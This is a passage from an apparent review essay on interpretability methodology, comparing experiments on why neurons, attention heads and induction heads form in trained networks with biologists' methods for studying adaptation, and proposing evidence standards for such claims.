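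These classifiers therefore learn more selectivity than they need. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) even suggested that studying selective neurons might mislead researchers trying to understand how networks work. It was still unclear why training kept producing these neurons.

### What the first epoch changes

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer in the training of a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on the full ImageNet collection. They divided the network into four modules and measured selectivity after every epoch (one pass through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

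In the first three modules, ablating the selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, though the pattern was unclear in the second module. In all three, it never did more damage than ablating random neurons. In the last module, ablating the selective neurons did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output.

The team then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, with α at −20, and varied when it was active.

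| When the penalty was active | Accuracy compared with normal training |
|---|---|
| From the very start | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | About the same |

This appears to conflict with the earlier work. Both groups suppressed selectivity from the start, but accuracy held steady or rose in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments and fell in Ranadive and colleagues'. Much of the difference is probably due to the strength of the penalty. With α at −1, Ranadive and colleagues also found little difference between penalised and normal networks, and Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18 also did worse under strong penalties. ResNet18 did worse too when Ranadive and colleagues applied their strong penalty to it from the start. But the two groups also used different images and penalised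 different layers, and ResNet-50 showed no clear gain at −1, whereas ResNet18 had gained 2 points. Neither result establishes a general rule about suppressing selectivity from the start.

The evidence supports the claim that early selectivity helps a network get started, and that a network kept under a strong penalty from the beginning doesn't find a good substitute. Ranadive and colleagues go further and call the early selective neurons critical to successful training. That is too strong, because a network trained under the penalty for its first four epochs still caught up, as the middle row of the table shows.

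It is less clear why early selectivity might help. The activations of the first and last modules are much more similar early in training than they are later. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network is nearly linear at that stage, so the later layers can use crude class signals from the earlier ones as a shortcut. ResNets have connections that skip over layers, which would carry these signals. This explanation could easily be a just-so story, but someone could test it by weakening those connections and checking whether the early burst of selectivity shrinks.

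The paper also describes the selective neurons in the finished network as vestigial. The late penalty did no harm, so the network no longer needs them in the first three modules. But they aren't necessarily left over from the first epoch, because later training might produce them afresh. One test would be to count the selective neurons in the networks released from the penalty after four epochs. If the neurons are leftovers, those networks should end up with fewer than usual.

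Short summaries omit much of this history. Biderman and colleagues, for example, write that selective neurons turned out to damage performance, and that Ranadive and colleagues explained this by showing that they are a vestigial remnant of early training. But the damage appeared in ResNet18 and not in ResNet20 or VGG16, and the last module of ResNet-50 still relies on its selective neurons at the end of training. The summary also omits that the neurons seem to have been useful when they formed.

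### Suppressing grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra and Leavitt, ran the most thorough experiment of this kind on a language model in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained versions of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues call this weak evidence that the model needs the heads for grammar, because the heads and the rest of the model may have co-adapted.

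To track these heads, the team picked the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention link joined a word to its grammatical partner. In normal training this score jumped around step 20,000, and the loss dropped steeply at the same time. Soon afterwards the model got much better at BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

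The training intervention again added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · Σ γ

For each pair of grammatical partners in a sentence, γ is the strongest attention between them in any head. A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
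|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the heads throughout training lowered the grammar score and removed the sudden improvement. The score was only about two standard errors below the normal model's at either point, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. The timing also supports a connection, because the improvement in grammar still came after the jump in syntactic attention when the team shifted that jump earlier or later. Natural variation would not have revealed the connection, since syntactic attention and grammar scores showed no correlation across 25 ordinary BERT models.

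Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but a safer conclusion is that BERT learns grammar less well without it. A score of 0.62 is still well above guessing, and they accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps made models develop it sooner and more strongly afterwards, and gave them a slightly lower loss than normal models at 100,000 steps. The advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. When the suppression lasted much longer, the jump in syntactic attention never happened. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between syntactic attention and another strategy that also lowers the loss. This resembles what Lenski's group found, because what a network can still learn depends on what it has already learned.

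### What else a penalty changes

A penalty on one property can alter others. Grammatical partners often stand close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed BERT did pay less attention to its neighbours. That alone might have harmed its grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A good control would train another model with an equally strong penalty on attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically related. If that model's grammar did not suffer, the loss of syntactic attention would be a better explanation than the loss of attention to nearby words.

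An extra term in the loss may also do harm just by competing with the main task, and reversing the term's sign helps check for this. ResNet18 got better when Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity and worse when they rewarded it, so the mere presence of another term can't explain the improvement. In BERT, the loss rose whether the team suppressed or promoted syntactic attention, which makes the rise hard to interpret. The grammar score is more informative because it fell only when the team suppressed that attention.

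The reward for selectivity also made many of ResNet20's neurons stop responding to any input, which could have lowered accuracy by leaving a smaller working network. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a type of neuron that can't get stuck at zero. The dead neurons disappeared, but accuracy hardly recovered.

Switching a penalty off can do damage too. Chen and colleagues got their worst models when they stopped the suppression at around step 6,000, just as the competing strategy was taking hold. Stopping it well before or well after that point gave better models, so a researcher who tried only one stopping point could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Stopping later also left the models less time to recover by step 100,000, so the team compared them all again 50,000 steps after the suppression ended and found the same pattern.

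Another difficulty is that a different mechanism may take over, making a component look less useful than it is, much as gene duplicates hide the effect of a knockout. The suppressed BERT seems to have relied on words from further away. Its loss began to fall sharply around step 6,000, long before the normal model's did, and it learned to use long stretches of text before short ones. The experiment therefore compared syntactic attention with another strategy rather than with nothing in its place. When performance holds up under a penalty, the researcher should ablate parts of the retrained network to find the substitute mechanism, then train a network with both mechanisms suppressed. Leavitt and Morcos's search for selective directions checks for only the simplest kind of substitute.

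Finally, one penalty acted on the average selectivity of a whole network, and the other on whichever head attended most strongly to a grammatical partner, so researchers can't use either result to explain why a particular cat neuron exists. They can narrow the target, as Leavitt and Morcos did by penalising only the first three or the last three layers. ResNet20 lost little or nothing when they suppressed selectivity in its first layers, but it did worse when they suppressed it in its last ones. Researchers could also penalise a single head, with the same penalty on another head in the same layer as a control. But if the job moves to a neighbouring head, it makes more sense to ask why the network has any head of this kind than why it has that particular one.

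### Removing the benefit

To test the origin claim about the quotation head, a researcher would retrain the model without any reward for predicting closing marks. One way is to give each token *t* a weight *m* in the loss:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*ₜ / Σ *m*ₜ

Setting *m* to 0 for closing quotation marks means that the model still reads them but gains nothing by predicting them. The same trick works for brackets, and the combinations separate rival histories:

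| Tokens with no reward | Head arose for quotations | Head arose for brackets | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation marks | Doesn't form | Forms | Forms |
| Closing brackets | Forms | Doesn't form | Forms |
| Both | Doesn't form | Doesn't form | Doesn't form |
| Equally many other tokens | Forms | Forms | Forms |

The last row controls for the effect of training on less data. The researcher also has to identify the head by its attention, because a head that never learned to help with quotations might still track them. Any of these changes may only delay the head's formation, so the runs have to be long enough to show whether it forms late or not at all.

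Usually nobody knows in advance which text to remove. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate it from the slopes. Let *f* measure how strongly a head shows a certain behaviour, and let θ stand for that head's weights. A small training step on a piece of text *z* changes *f* by about

−η · (∂*L*(*z*)/∂θ) · (∂*f*/∂θ)

which is positive if the step that lowers the loss on *z* also strengthens the behaviour. Their full score includes a correction for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

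They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, keeping the original seeds and data order. They targeted two kinds of attention head: previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before, and induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. During the part of training when these heads normally form, they cancelled the updates from the highest-scoring texts, at most a tenth of the total. Both kinds of head then formed later or more weakly in that period. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had little effect.

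Many of the top-scoring texts for the induction heads were highly repetitive, such as computer markup, database rows and strings of repeated nonsense. This fits the idea that the heads arise because copying helps the network predict repetitive text. But the scores were for whole texts, and these texts have other things in common besides repetition. A stricter control would remove text that is equally repetitive or equally odd but has a low score.

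The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the removed texts, so the results don't support the paper's description of those texts as necessary. The induction score rose noticeably even when the team cancelled the updates from a random 95 percent of texts. The top texts determined how fast the heads formed, but what made them form was spread across the data. Biderman and colleagues also distinguish the question of which examples mattered in one actual training run from the question of which would matter if the data came in another order. Chen, Luo and Pan kept the original order, so they addressed the first question.

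Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, had a stronger effect in a model with only 3 million weights. They first estimated how each of the model's parts would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. They collected these responses in a matrix χ, so that a small change Δ*h* in the weights on the data should change the model's structure by

Δμ = χ · Δ*h*

Solving this equation in reverse gives the change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. Giving more weight to the tokens this method picked out made the model's induction heads form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed the heads or prevented them from forming. These results are closer to what an origin claim predicts than a delay alone would be. However, the method chooses tokens by their effect on the structure, and someone still has to work out what those tokens have in common.

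### When the loss can't explain the choice

Wang and Murfet also studied a case in which two mechanisms lower the training loss equally. They trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correct. One possible algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested. The other only checks that there are the same number of opening and closing brackets, so it would wrongly accept "())(". Both algorithms gave the right answer on every training example.

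Here it is true of either algorithm that it lowered the loss, so this can't explain why a network learned one and not the other. Wang and Murfet's explanation relies on a theory of how learning favours simple solutions. Each solution has a number λ, unrelated to the λ of weight decay, that is lower if more of the network's weights can vary without raising the loss. If two solutions fit *n* examples equally well, the theory gives

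log odds in favour of A over B ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) · log *n*

With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 makes the simpler solution about 100 times as likely. The theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, and its application to gradient descent is still a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges.

The theory predicted that changing how often certain sequences appear should make one solution less simple than the other, even if both still get every answer right. The most influential sequences were near misses, which were almost nested or almost equal in number. When Wang and Murfet retrained networks on data with a different share of near misses, the proportion that learned each algorithm shifted. They could see this shift only because they trained many networks on each version of the data, since any single network might have learned either algorithm.

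## Comparing independent training runs

Wang and Murfet needed many networks to see the effect of their change to the data. Separately trained networks can also provide evidence when nobody has altered the training. Biologists compare species in this way and call it the comparative method. If unrelated species with the same problem keep evolving the same trait, and species without the problem don't, the trait probably has something to do with the problem. For the quotation head, we would check whether separately trained models develop such a head when tracking quotations lowers their loss, but not otherwise.

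### Traits that arose many times, and traits that arose once

Some lizards have fringes of scales on their toes. Leroi, Rose and Lauder (1994), in *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?*, count this among the best cases for the method, because the fringes evolved separately at least 26 times in seven families and are generally associated with a particular type of ground. Some kind of projection on the toe therefore probably helps a lizard run on sand. This conclusion doesn't extend to the exact shape of the fringe, since lizards in the same environment can have different fringes.

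Climbing salamanders are a much weaker case. In one group, unusual ankle bones and climbing each arose once, at the same point in the family tree. Biologists had called the bones an adaptation for climbing, but anything else that changed at about that time could explain the bones equally well. Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993), in *Adaptations and History*, warned that a trait with a single origin is especially hard to explain from history. A researcher who has found a head in only one network has the same difficulty explaining it.

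Even when a trait has evolved independently many times, its correlation with another trait can be misleading. Leroi and colleagues describe three histories that would make two traits go together across many species: the same genes affect both traits and selection acts on only one, one trait influences how the other develops, or the environment favours each trait separately. Large mammals, for example, have large brains. Biologists have explained this by selection on body size, selection on brain size, the mother's metabolism and the length of pregnancy, and the averages for each species can't distinguish between these explanations. An attention head and a behaviour that appear in the same networks could likewise have a common cause.

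### Relatives are not separate evidence

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that biologists had overcounted the evidence in most comparative studies. If two species differ in both brain and body size, they can't show that the sizes are related, because any two points lie on a line. If each species then splits into 100 nearly identical daughter species, a biologist who samples 50 of the 200 will probably find a significant correlation, although the evidence still comes from two species. In another of Felsenstein's examples, 40 species in two groups of relatives provided closer to 3 independent data points than 40.

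Language models have families too. Developers often take a base model, which has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller set of data. The copies start with all of the base model's heads. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain head and a certain behaviour agree in 12 models, so that each model has both or neither. If agreement in each model had an even chance, the probability of 12 agreements would be

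(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096

But if the 12 models are copies of three base models and inherited both the head and the behaviour, there were only three chances to disagree:

(1/2)³ = 1/8

With three base models, the probability that all three agree by luck is 1/8, and adding more copies of them can't bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05. That takes at least five independent models, since the probability is about 0.06 (1/16) with four and about 0.03 (1/32) with five. The difference between copies and independent models matters even more if the researcher searched for the pattern. Among 144 candidate heads with no real connection to the behaviour, about 18 would agree with it in all three base models by luck.

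Related models can still be useful if the researcher compares them with each other. Let *A* be a base model's score for some trait, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the changes that two rounds of fine-tuning made to it. The difference between the copies is

(*A* + *c*₁) − (*A* + *c*₂) = *c*₁ − *c*₂

so whatever they inherited drops out. Felsenstein credits a student, whose name he never learned, with the suggestion of comparing pairs such as two seals, two whales and two bats. For models, one would take a pair of copies from each of several base models and ask whether the copy with more of the trait also shows more of the behaviour. This tests what fine-tuning changed, though, and says little about why the base model developed the trait.

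Researchers don't always know which models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) built family trees for 111 open models and 14 of OpenAI's by comparing how they continue the same texts. Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom models fell on distinct branches, so a sample of over a hundred models may come from only a few separate origins. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) leaves out merged models, which don't fit on a tree because they combine the weights of two or more parents.

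Two runs of the same recipe from different seeds count as separate origins in this sense. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) trained two models on the same data, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data, and its tests correctly classified them as independent at four checkpoints between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. The two models still shared their data and design, and either could give both the same trait.

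### A head that predicts a rule and works against it

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that random variation between training runs is a useful tool. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across many random starts, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which Saphra co-wrote, shows what such a link can and can't establish.

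Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on a bracket task like Wang and Murfet's, in which the nesting rule and the counting rule both fit the training data. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. They trained each of these 18 designs 15 times, combining five random starts with three data orders. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy. They then tested the networks on 1,000 sequences such as ")(", where the two rules disagree.

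In a badly nested sequence of this kind, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at some point. Some heads attended differently to the positions where they did. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly applied the nesting rule to the new sequences, and 68 percent of those that mostly applied the rule had such a head. The researchers identified the heads using only familiar sequences, so they were predicting how the networks would handle the new ones.

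Part of the correlation came from the networks' designs, meaning their depth and weight decay. Design strongly affected which rule a network learned, and it predicted the rule on held-out networks better than the heads did. A predictor based on design had a 0.95 chance of ranking a random nesting network above a random other one, compared with 0.85 for a predictor based on the heads and 0.5 for guessing. When the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the predictors' training data, the score for design fell to 0.54, while the score for the heads fell only to 0.73. The heads therefore carry some information that the design doesn't.

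Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads consistently attended to the faulty positions then followed the rule less, as expected. Other networks had "sign-matching" heads, which attended to the faulty positions only if the sequence also ended with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attended to the rest. These networks followed the rule *more* after the ablation, so the sign-matching heads had been working against the rule even though their presence was a sign that a network followed it.

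This reversal depends on how the researchers classified the heads. It appeared when they used the heads' attention on the new sequences, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads behave differently than on familiar ones. When they used attention on familiar sequences instead, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either spandrels, formed as a side effect of learning to check nesting, or useful heads that malfunction on unfamiliar input. They reject the idea that the heads are leftovers, because weight decay made the heads more common. That is suggestive, but weight decay also pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, which would have made anything that accompanies the rule more common too.

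The evidence for a leftover from earlier in training is stronger in the one-layer networks. Of the 30 trained without weight decay, 18 judged the new sequences by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the training data. None of the 60 trained with weight decay did so. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting brackets also seemed to use the first-bracket rule earlier in training. The old rule apparently survived in some networks, suppressed on familiar sequences but not on new ones.

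In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models had learned to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammatical rule moves "does" to the front, whereas one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In 59 models, an early attention head attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary. We can estimate from the published figures that about 45 of these 59 models followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. Ablating the heads changed this behaviour by less than one percentage point on average. The heads and the rule are linked, probably because the same course of training tends to produce both.

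### How much recurs from seed to seed

Sometimes the question is simply whether a component appears again. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that shared an architecture and training data but had different random starts. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the others whose activations were most closely correlated with it over 100 million tokens. A search through thousands of neurons will always find some correlation, so they subtracted the best result from random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

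excess = average of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the mixtures reach 0.2, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) met this threshold. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but it was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small.

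The neurons that recurred were often easy to describe. Some responded to a single letter (18 of the 26 letters had one), some to a comma just before the current token, and some to a position in the text. But many seemed to be duplicates, including 105 neurons that responded to the beginning of the text. Gurnee and colleagues considered whether some were left over from early training, but few had nearly identical weights, so they thought it more likely that the duplicates differ on rarer inputs or average out one another's errors. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early, that over 80 percent remain universal at later checkpoints, and that ablating them raises the loss considerably. The ablations are evidence that the network depends on these neurons. But a side effect could also recur across runs, and ablating it would also raise the loss if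 the rest of the network had adapted to it.

Two networks may have learned the same things even if only a small share of their neurons match. If one model has a neuron that responds to French and another spreads the same signal evenly over 100 independent neurons, none of the 100 will have a correlation above 0.1 with the French neuron. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from small models that models trained from different seeds learn the same features along rotated directions, so the features match only after one model's activation space is rotated to fit the other's. A researcher who allows such a rotation should fit it on one set of texts and test it on another, because a flexible enough mapping will fit almost anything.

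Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features, also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network from different random seeds. They paired features across autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of features were shared in part of Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent in Pythia 160M. Even across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one. Some unshared features had good explanations, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

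If autoencoders trained on two different networks share 30 percent of their features, that may be no less than the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same network. Researchers should measure this baseline before comparing networks. The overlap also depends on the autoencoders used. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older design, with smaller autoencoders and with longer training.

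### The same job in different heads

A kind of component may recur across runs, as with the lizards' toe fringes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At every size that learned the Mary and John task, one of the four, name movers (the heads that copy the correct name to the output) appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

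Individual heads didn't always keep the same function throughout training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head raised the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Its effect faded near the end of training as a head in the last layer took over that function. The model's performance remained steady. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the effect on the Mary and John task passed through each step of the circuit. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the output, and they didn't shift sharply when heads changed function.

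For a maintenance claim, this means that training may preserve an operation without preserving the head that performs it. Biderman and colleagues point out that a researcher who averages over seeds is treating the differences between them as noise. That is fine for explaining why models of this kind have name movers, but not why a particular head is the name mover in one model.

The comparison across sizes also somewhat supports the claim that copy suppression is a general operation. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads suppress the correct name. In the Pythia models they help, because they most strongly suppress the name that appears twice, which is the wrong answer. If the heads' function were to oppose the right answer on this task, they would suppress the correct name most in the Pythia models too.

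The evidence covers fewer independent cases than circuits. Pythia provides 154 checkpoints of each model, but a model's checkpoints all come from the same training run, so they aren't independent. Models of different sizes come from separate runs, but they share the same data and nearly the same design. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

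### Across architectures

A trait that appears in models with different designs is harder to attribute to one architecture. Results from 2026 suggest that such models share broad operations but differ in the details. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined three models with about a billion weights. In all three, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences formed within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training, but the circuits that combined them differed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models of computer code developed circuitry for the same concepts, but in different layers and through different steps. With only two models, the study couldn't determine whether the data, the design or the random initialization caused these differences.

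*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which studies Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, reports that only 5 percent of features transfer between architectures. Given Paulo and Belrose's results, such a low figure can be hard to interpret without knowing how many features transfer between two runs of the same architecture.

High figures have a similar problem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly different language models represent the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training drives models apart. But the trained models' similarity may not be left over from before training, since training could have removed what the random networks shared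 and taught the models other shared features.

### When the whole sample has the same cause

Models from competing companies can share a trait that isn't useful because they learned from similar data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four families of language models on features of 300 writing systems. The families differed in architecture, training methods and developer, yet they made errors in the same direction on the same features. The paper attributes these shared errors to the web text that all of the models learned from. A useless component could also recur across models because of shared data, or because every developer used a similar architecture or optimiser.

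To rule this out, researchers have to vary the supposed cause and see whether the trait changes with it. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) did this using a measure of how quickly a model's output changes as noise increases. In ready-made models with different architectures, the measure ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. The researchers then gave all of them the same extra training, which taught them to represent sentences with related meanings similarly, and the range narrowed to 1.41–1.57. Nine models already in use had about the same value, while the values of models that never had this kind of training still differed. The training objective therefore seems to produce the common value. But the value could be a by-product, because the experiment doesn't show that it helps a model meet the objective.

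A researcher could repeat the retraining test for the quotation head with ten models from different seeds, training five normally and five with no reward for closing quotation marks.

| Normal training | No reward for closing marks | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Head in 5 of 5 | Head in 0 of 5 | The head forms because it helps to predict closing marks |
| Head in 5 of 5 | Head in 5 of 5 | Something else that the runs share produces the head |
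| Head in 2 of 5 | Head in 0 of 5 | The reward may matter, but networks can manage without the head |

If the reward made no difference and five of the ten models happened to form the head, the chance that they would be exactly the five with normal training is 1 in 252. In the second row, the head forms in every run, so someone who had trained only the first five models would seem to have the strongest possible evidence.

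## Judging the whole case: proposed standards applied to induction heads

Retraining ten models could settle why the quotation head forms, but it would not test the other claims about the head. To judge a whole paper, a reader needs to know how much evidence each claim requires. Biologists have argued about this since the 1960s, and interpretability researchers have recently begun to propose standards. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, are a good test case because researchers have studied few other components of language models as much.

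### What biologists ask for

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams called adaptation a "special and onerous concept" that biologists should invoke only when they have to. A useful effect isn't enough to show adaptation. A fox that walks to a henhouse through deep snow leaves a path that makes its next trip easier, but nobody needs to suppose its paws evolved to pack snow. A flying fish must return to the water to survive, but its weight is enough to explain why it falls back. For a network component, Williams's rule means first checking whether the architecture, the random initialization or the formation of some other component already explains it. Mayr gave the opposite advice, which was to try adaptive explanations first.

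Robert Brandon's *Adaptation and Environment* (1990) lists five things that an ideally complete explanation of an adaptation would include. Only some have a counterpart in an ordinary training run.

| Brandon's requirement | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Evidence that selection took place | Partial: a record of how each step changed the component and the loss |
| An ecological explanation of why some variants did better | An explanation of why the component lowers the loss on this data |
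| Evidence that the trait is heritable | None |
| The structure of the population, including gene flow and differences in environment | None |
| Which forms of the trait evolved from which | Checkpoints |

The heritability and population structure requirements don't apply, because an ordinary training run has no population or offspring. Fine-tuned copies do inherit a base model's heads, but most of those heads formed before anyone made the copies. Even the first requirement means something different here, since no variant of the network outcompetes another. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that ideas about evolution don't carry over easily to artificial systems.

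Mark Olson and Alfonso Arroyo-Santos, in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why To Do It That Way)* (2015), care more about the mix of evidence than about a complete list. Biologists compare species, measure variation and survival within populations, and calculate which design would work best. Each approach makes assumptions that only the others can test. For example, a comparison across species assumes that the trait varied and affected survival in ancestors that nobody observed. Some of these assumptions remain even in the best cases, and biologists accept them because they would explain the evidence so well if true. Interpretability researchers can often replace such assumptions with observations by running checkpoints saved earlier in training.

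### What interpretability researchers ask for

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos grade hypotheses by how easily a result could contradict them. The claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function is very weak, because no result could contradict it. Predicting that such neurons exist is weak, since they could exist without mattering. Predicting that removing them will lower accuracy is average. A strong hypothesis predicts which neurons matter, for which images and by how much. For example, if single neurons matter, ablating neurons that respond to curves should hurt accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network relies instead on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should hurt accuracy more than removing single neurons.

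This is a real improvement, but even the strong version concerns only dependence, not why training produced the neurons.

Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea of a severe test, which a false explanation would probably fail. They suggest asking how likely the method would be to reveal the proposed mechanism's absence if it were absent. One way to find out is to try the method on a system whose design is already known. The explanation's predictions should also differ from those for an untrained network and from those of any plausible rival mechanism.

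Fixing a numerical threshold before the analysis stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim that fails, but the claim must also be able to fail the test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four thresholds for a complete description of a small transformer. One required the description's weights to match the network's, but the description had been built from those weights. Two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions, but the method of prediction was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Only the fourth, which limited the error in matching the network's behaviour, was a real test, and the description's error was 1.74 times the limit. The paper reports all of this. When it applied the description to networks trained from other seeds, where the predictions could be wrong, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

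Hu and colleagues propose five principles, along with a reminder that every result depends on how it was measured. A researcher should:

1. treat the choice of neuron, head, feature or circuit as a hypothesis
2. distinguish information that is present from information the network uses
3. distinguish a component that matters from one whose operation is known
4. work out how the components depend on one another
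5. look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes, and revisit the first choice if necessary

A researcher could follow all five standards and still not know why training produced the component. The fifth comes closest to showing why, but a by-product can also recur in every training run.

Combining these proposals with the two historical claims gives a minimum for each kind of claim:

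| Claim | Least evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The description predicts responses on new text, including where there should be none, and beats the same procedure on untrained networks | The component responds about as often where the description says it shouldn't |
| Dependence | A fully specified ablation does more damage than the same ablation of similar components | It does no more damage than those controls, even with likely backups removed too |
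| Role | Editing the component's output changes behaviour as this operation predicts and as rival operations don't | The edit has the effect that a rival operation predicts |
| Origin | The component fails to form when training no longer rewards the stated effect, but forms when training loses an equal amount of other reward | The component forms as usual without that reward |
| Maintenance | The component fades when the reward stops after it has formed, but survives in a copy that continues normal training | It survives equally well in both copies, for long enough that a useless component would have faded |

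These are minimums for a first result in one kind of network. A claim about language models in general also needs independently trained models.

### How an induction head works

The claim to be judged is that induction heads exist because they enable a model to learn from examples in its prompt. The main source of this idea is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), though the hypothesis in that paper was more careful. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. Their hypothesis was about the role the heads play and whether in-context learning depends on them. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and didn't claim that in-context learning explains why the heads arose.

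Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and the model has just read "Mrs" again. An attention head compares a list of numbers computed at the current word, the query, with another list computed at each earlier word, the key. The better the match, the more attention the earlier word gets. Predicting "Dursley" takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that the word before was "Mrs".
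2. The induction head's key at "Dursley" includes this information, so it matches the query from the second "Mrs". The head attends to "Dursley" and raises its score as the next word.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including nonsense. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by what they do on repeated strings of random tokens, where they attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make it more likely. The rule can also mislead. After two mentions of Mrs Dursley, models with induction heads got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

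The activity claim deserves a high grade on repeated text, where it is close to a definition, but a lower one as a full description of what the heads do. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also respond to looser, more abstract patterns, and Redwood used causal scrubbing to show that a simple copying account left out information the heads used.

### Two meanings of learning from examples

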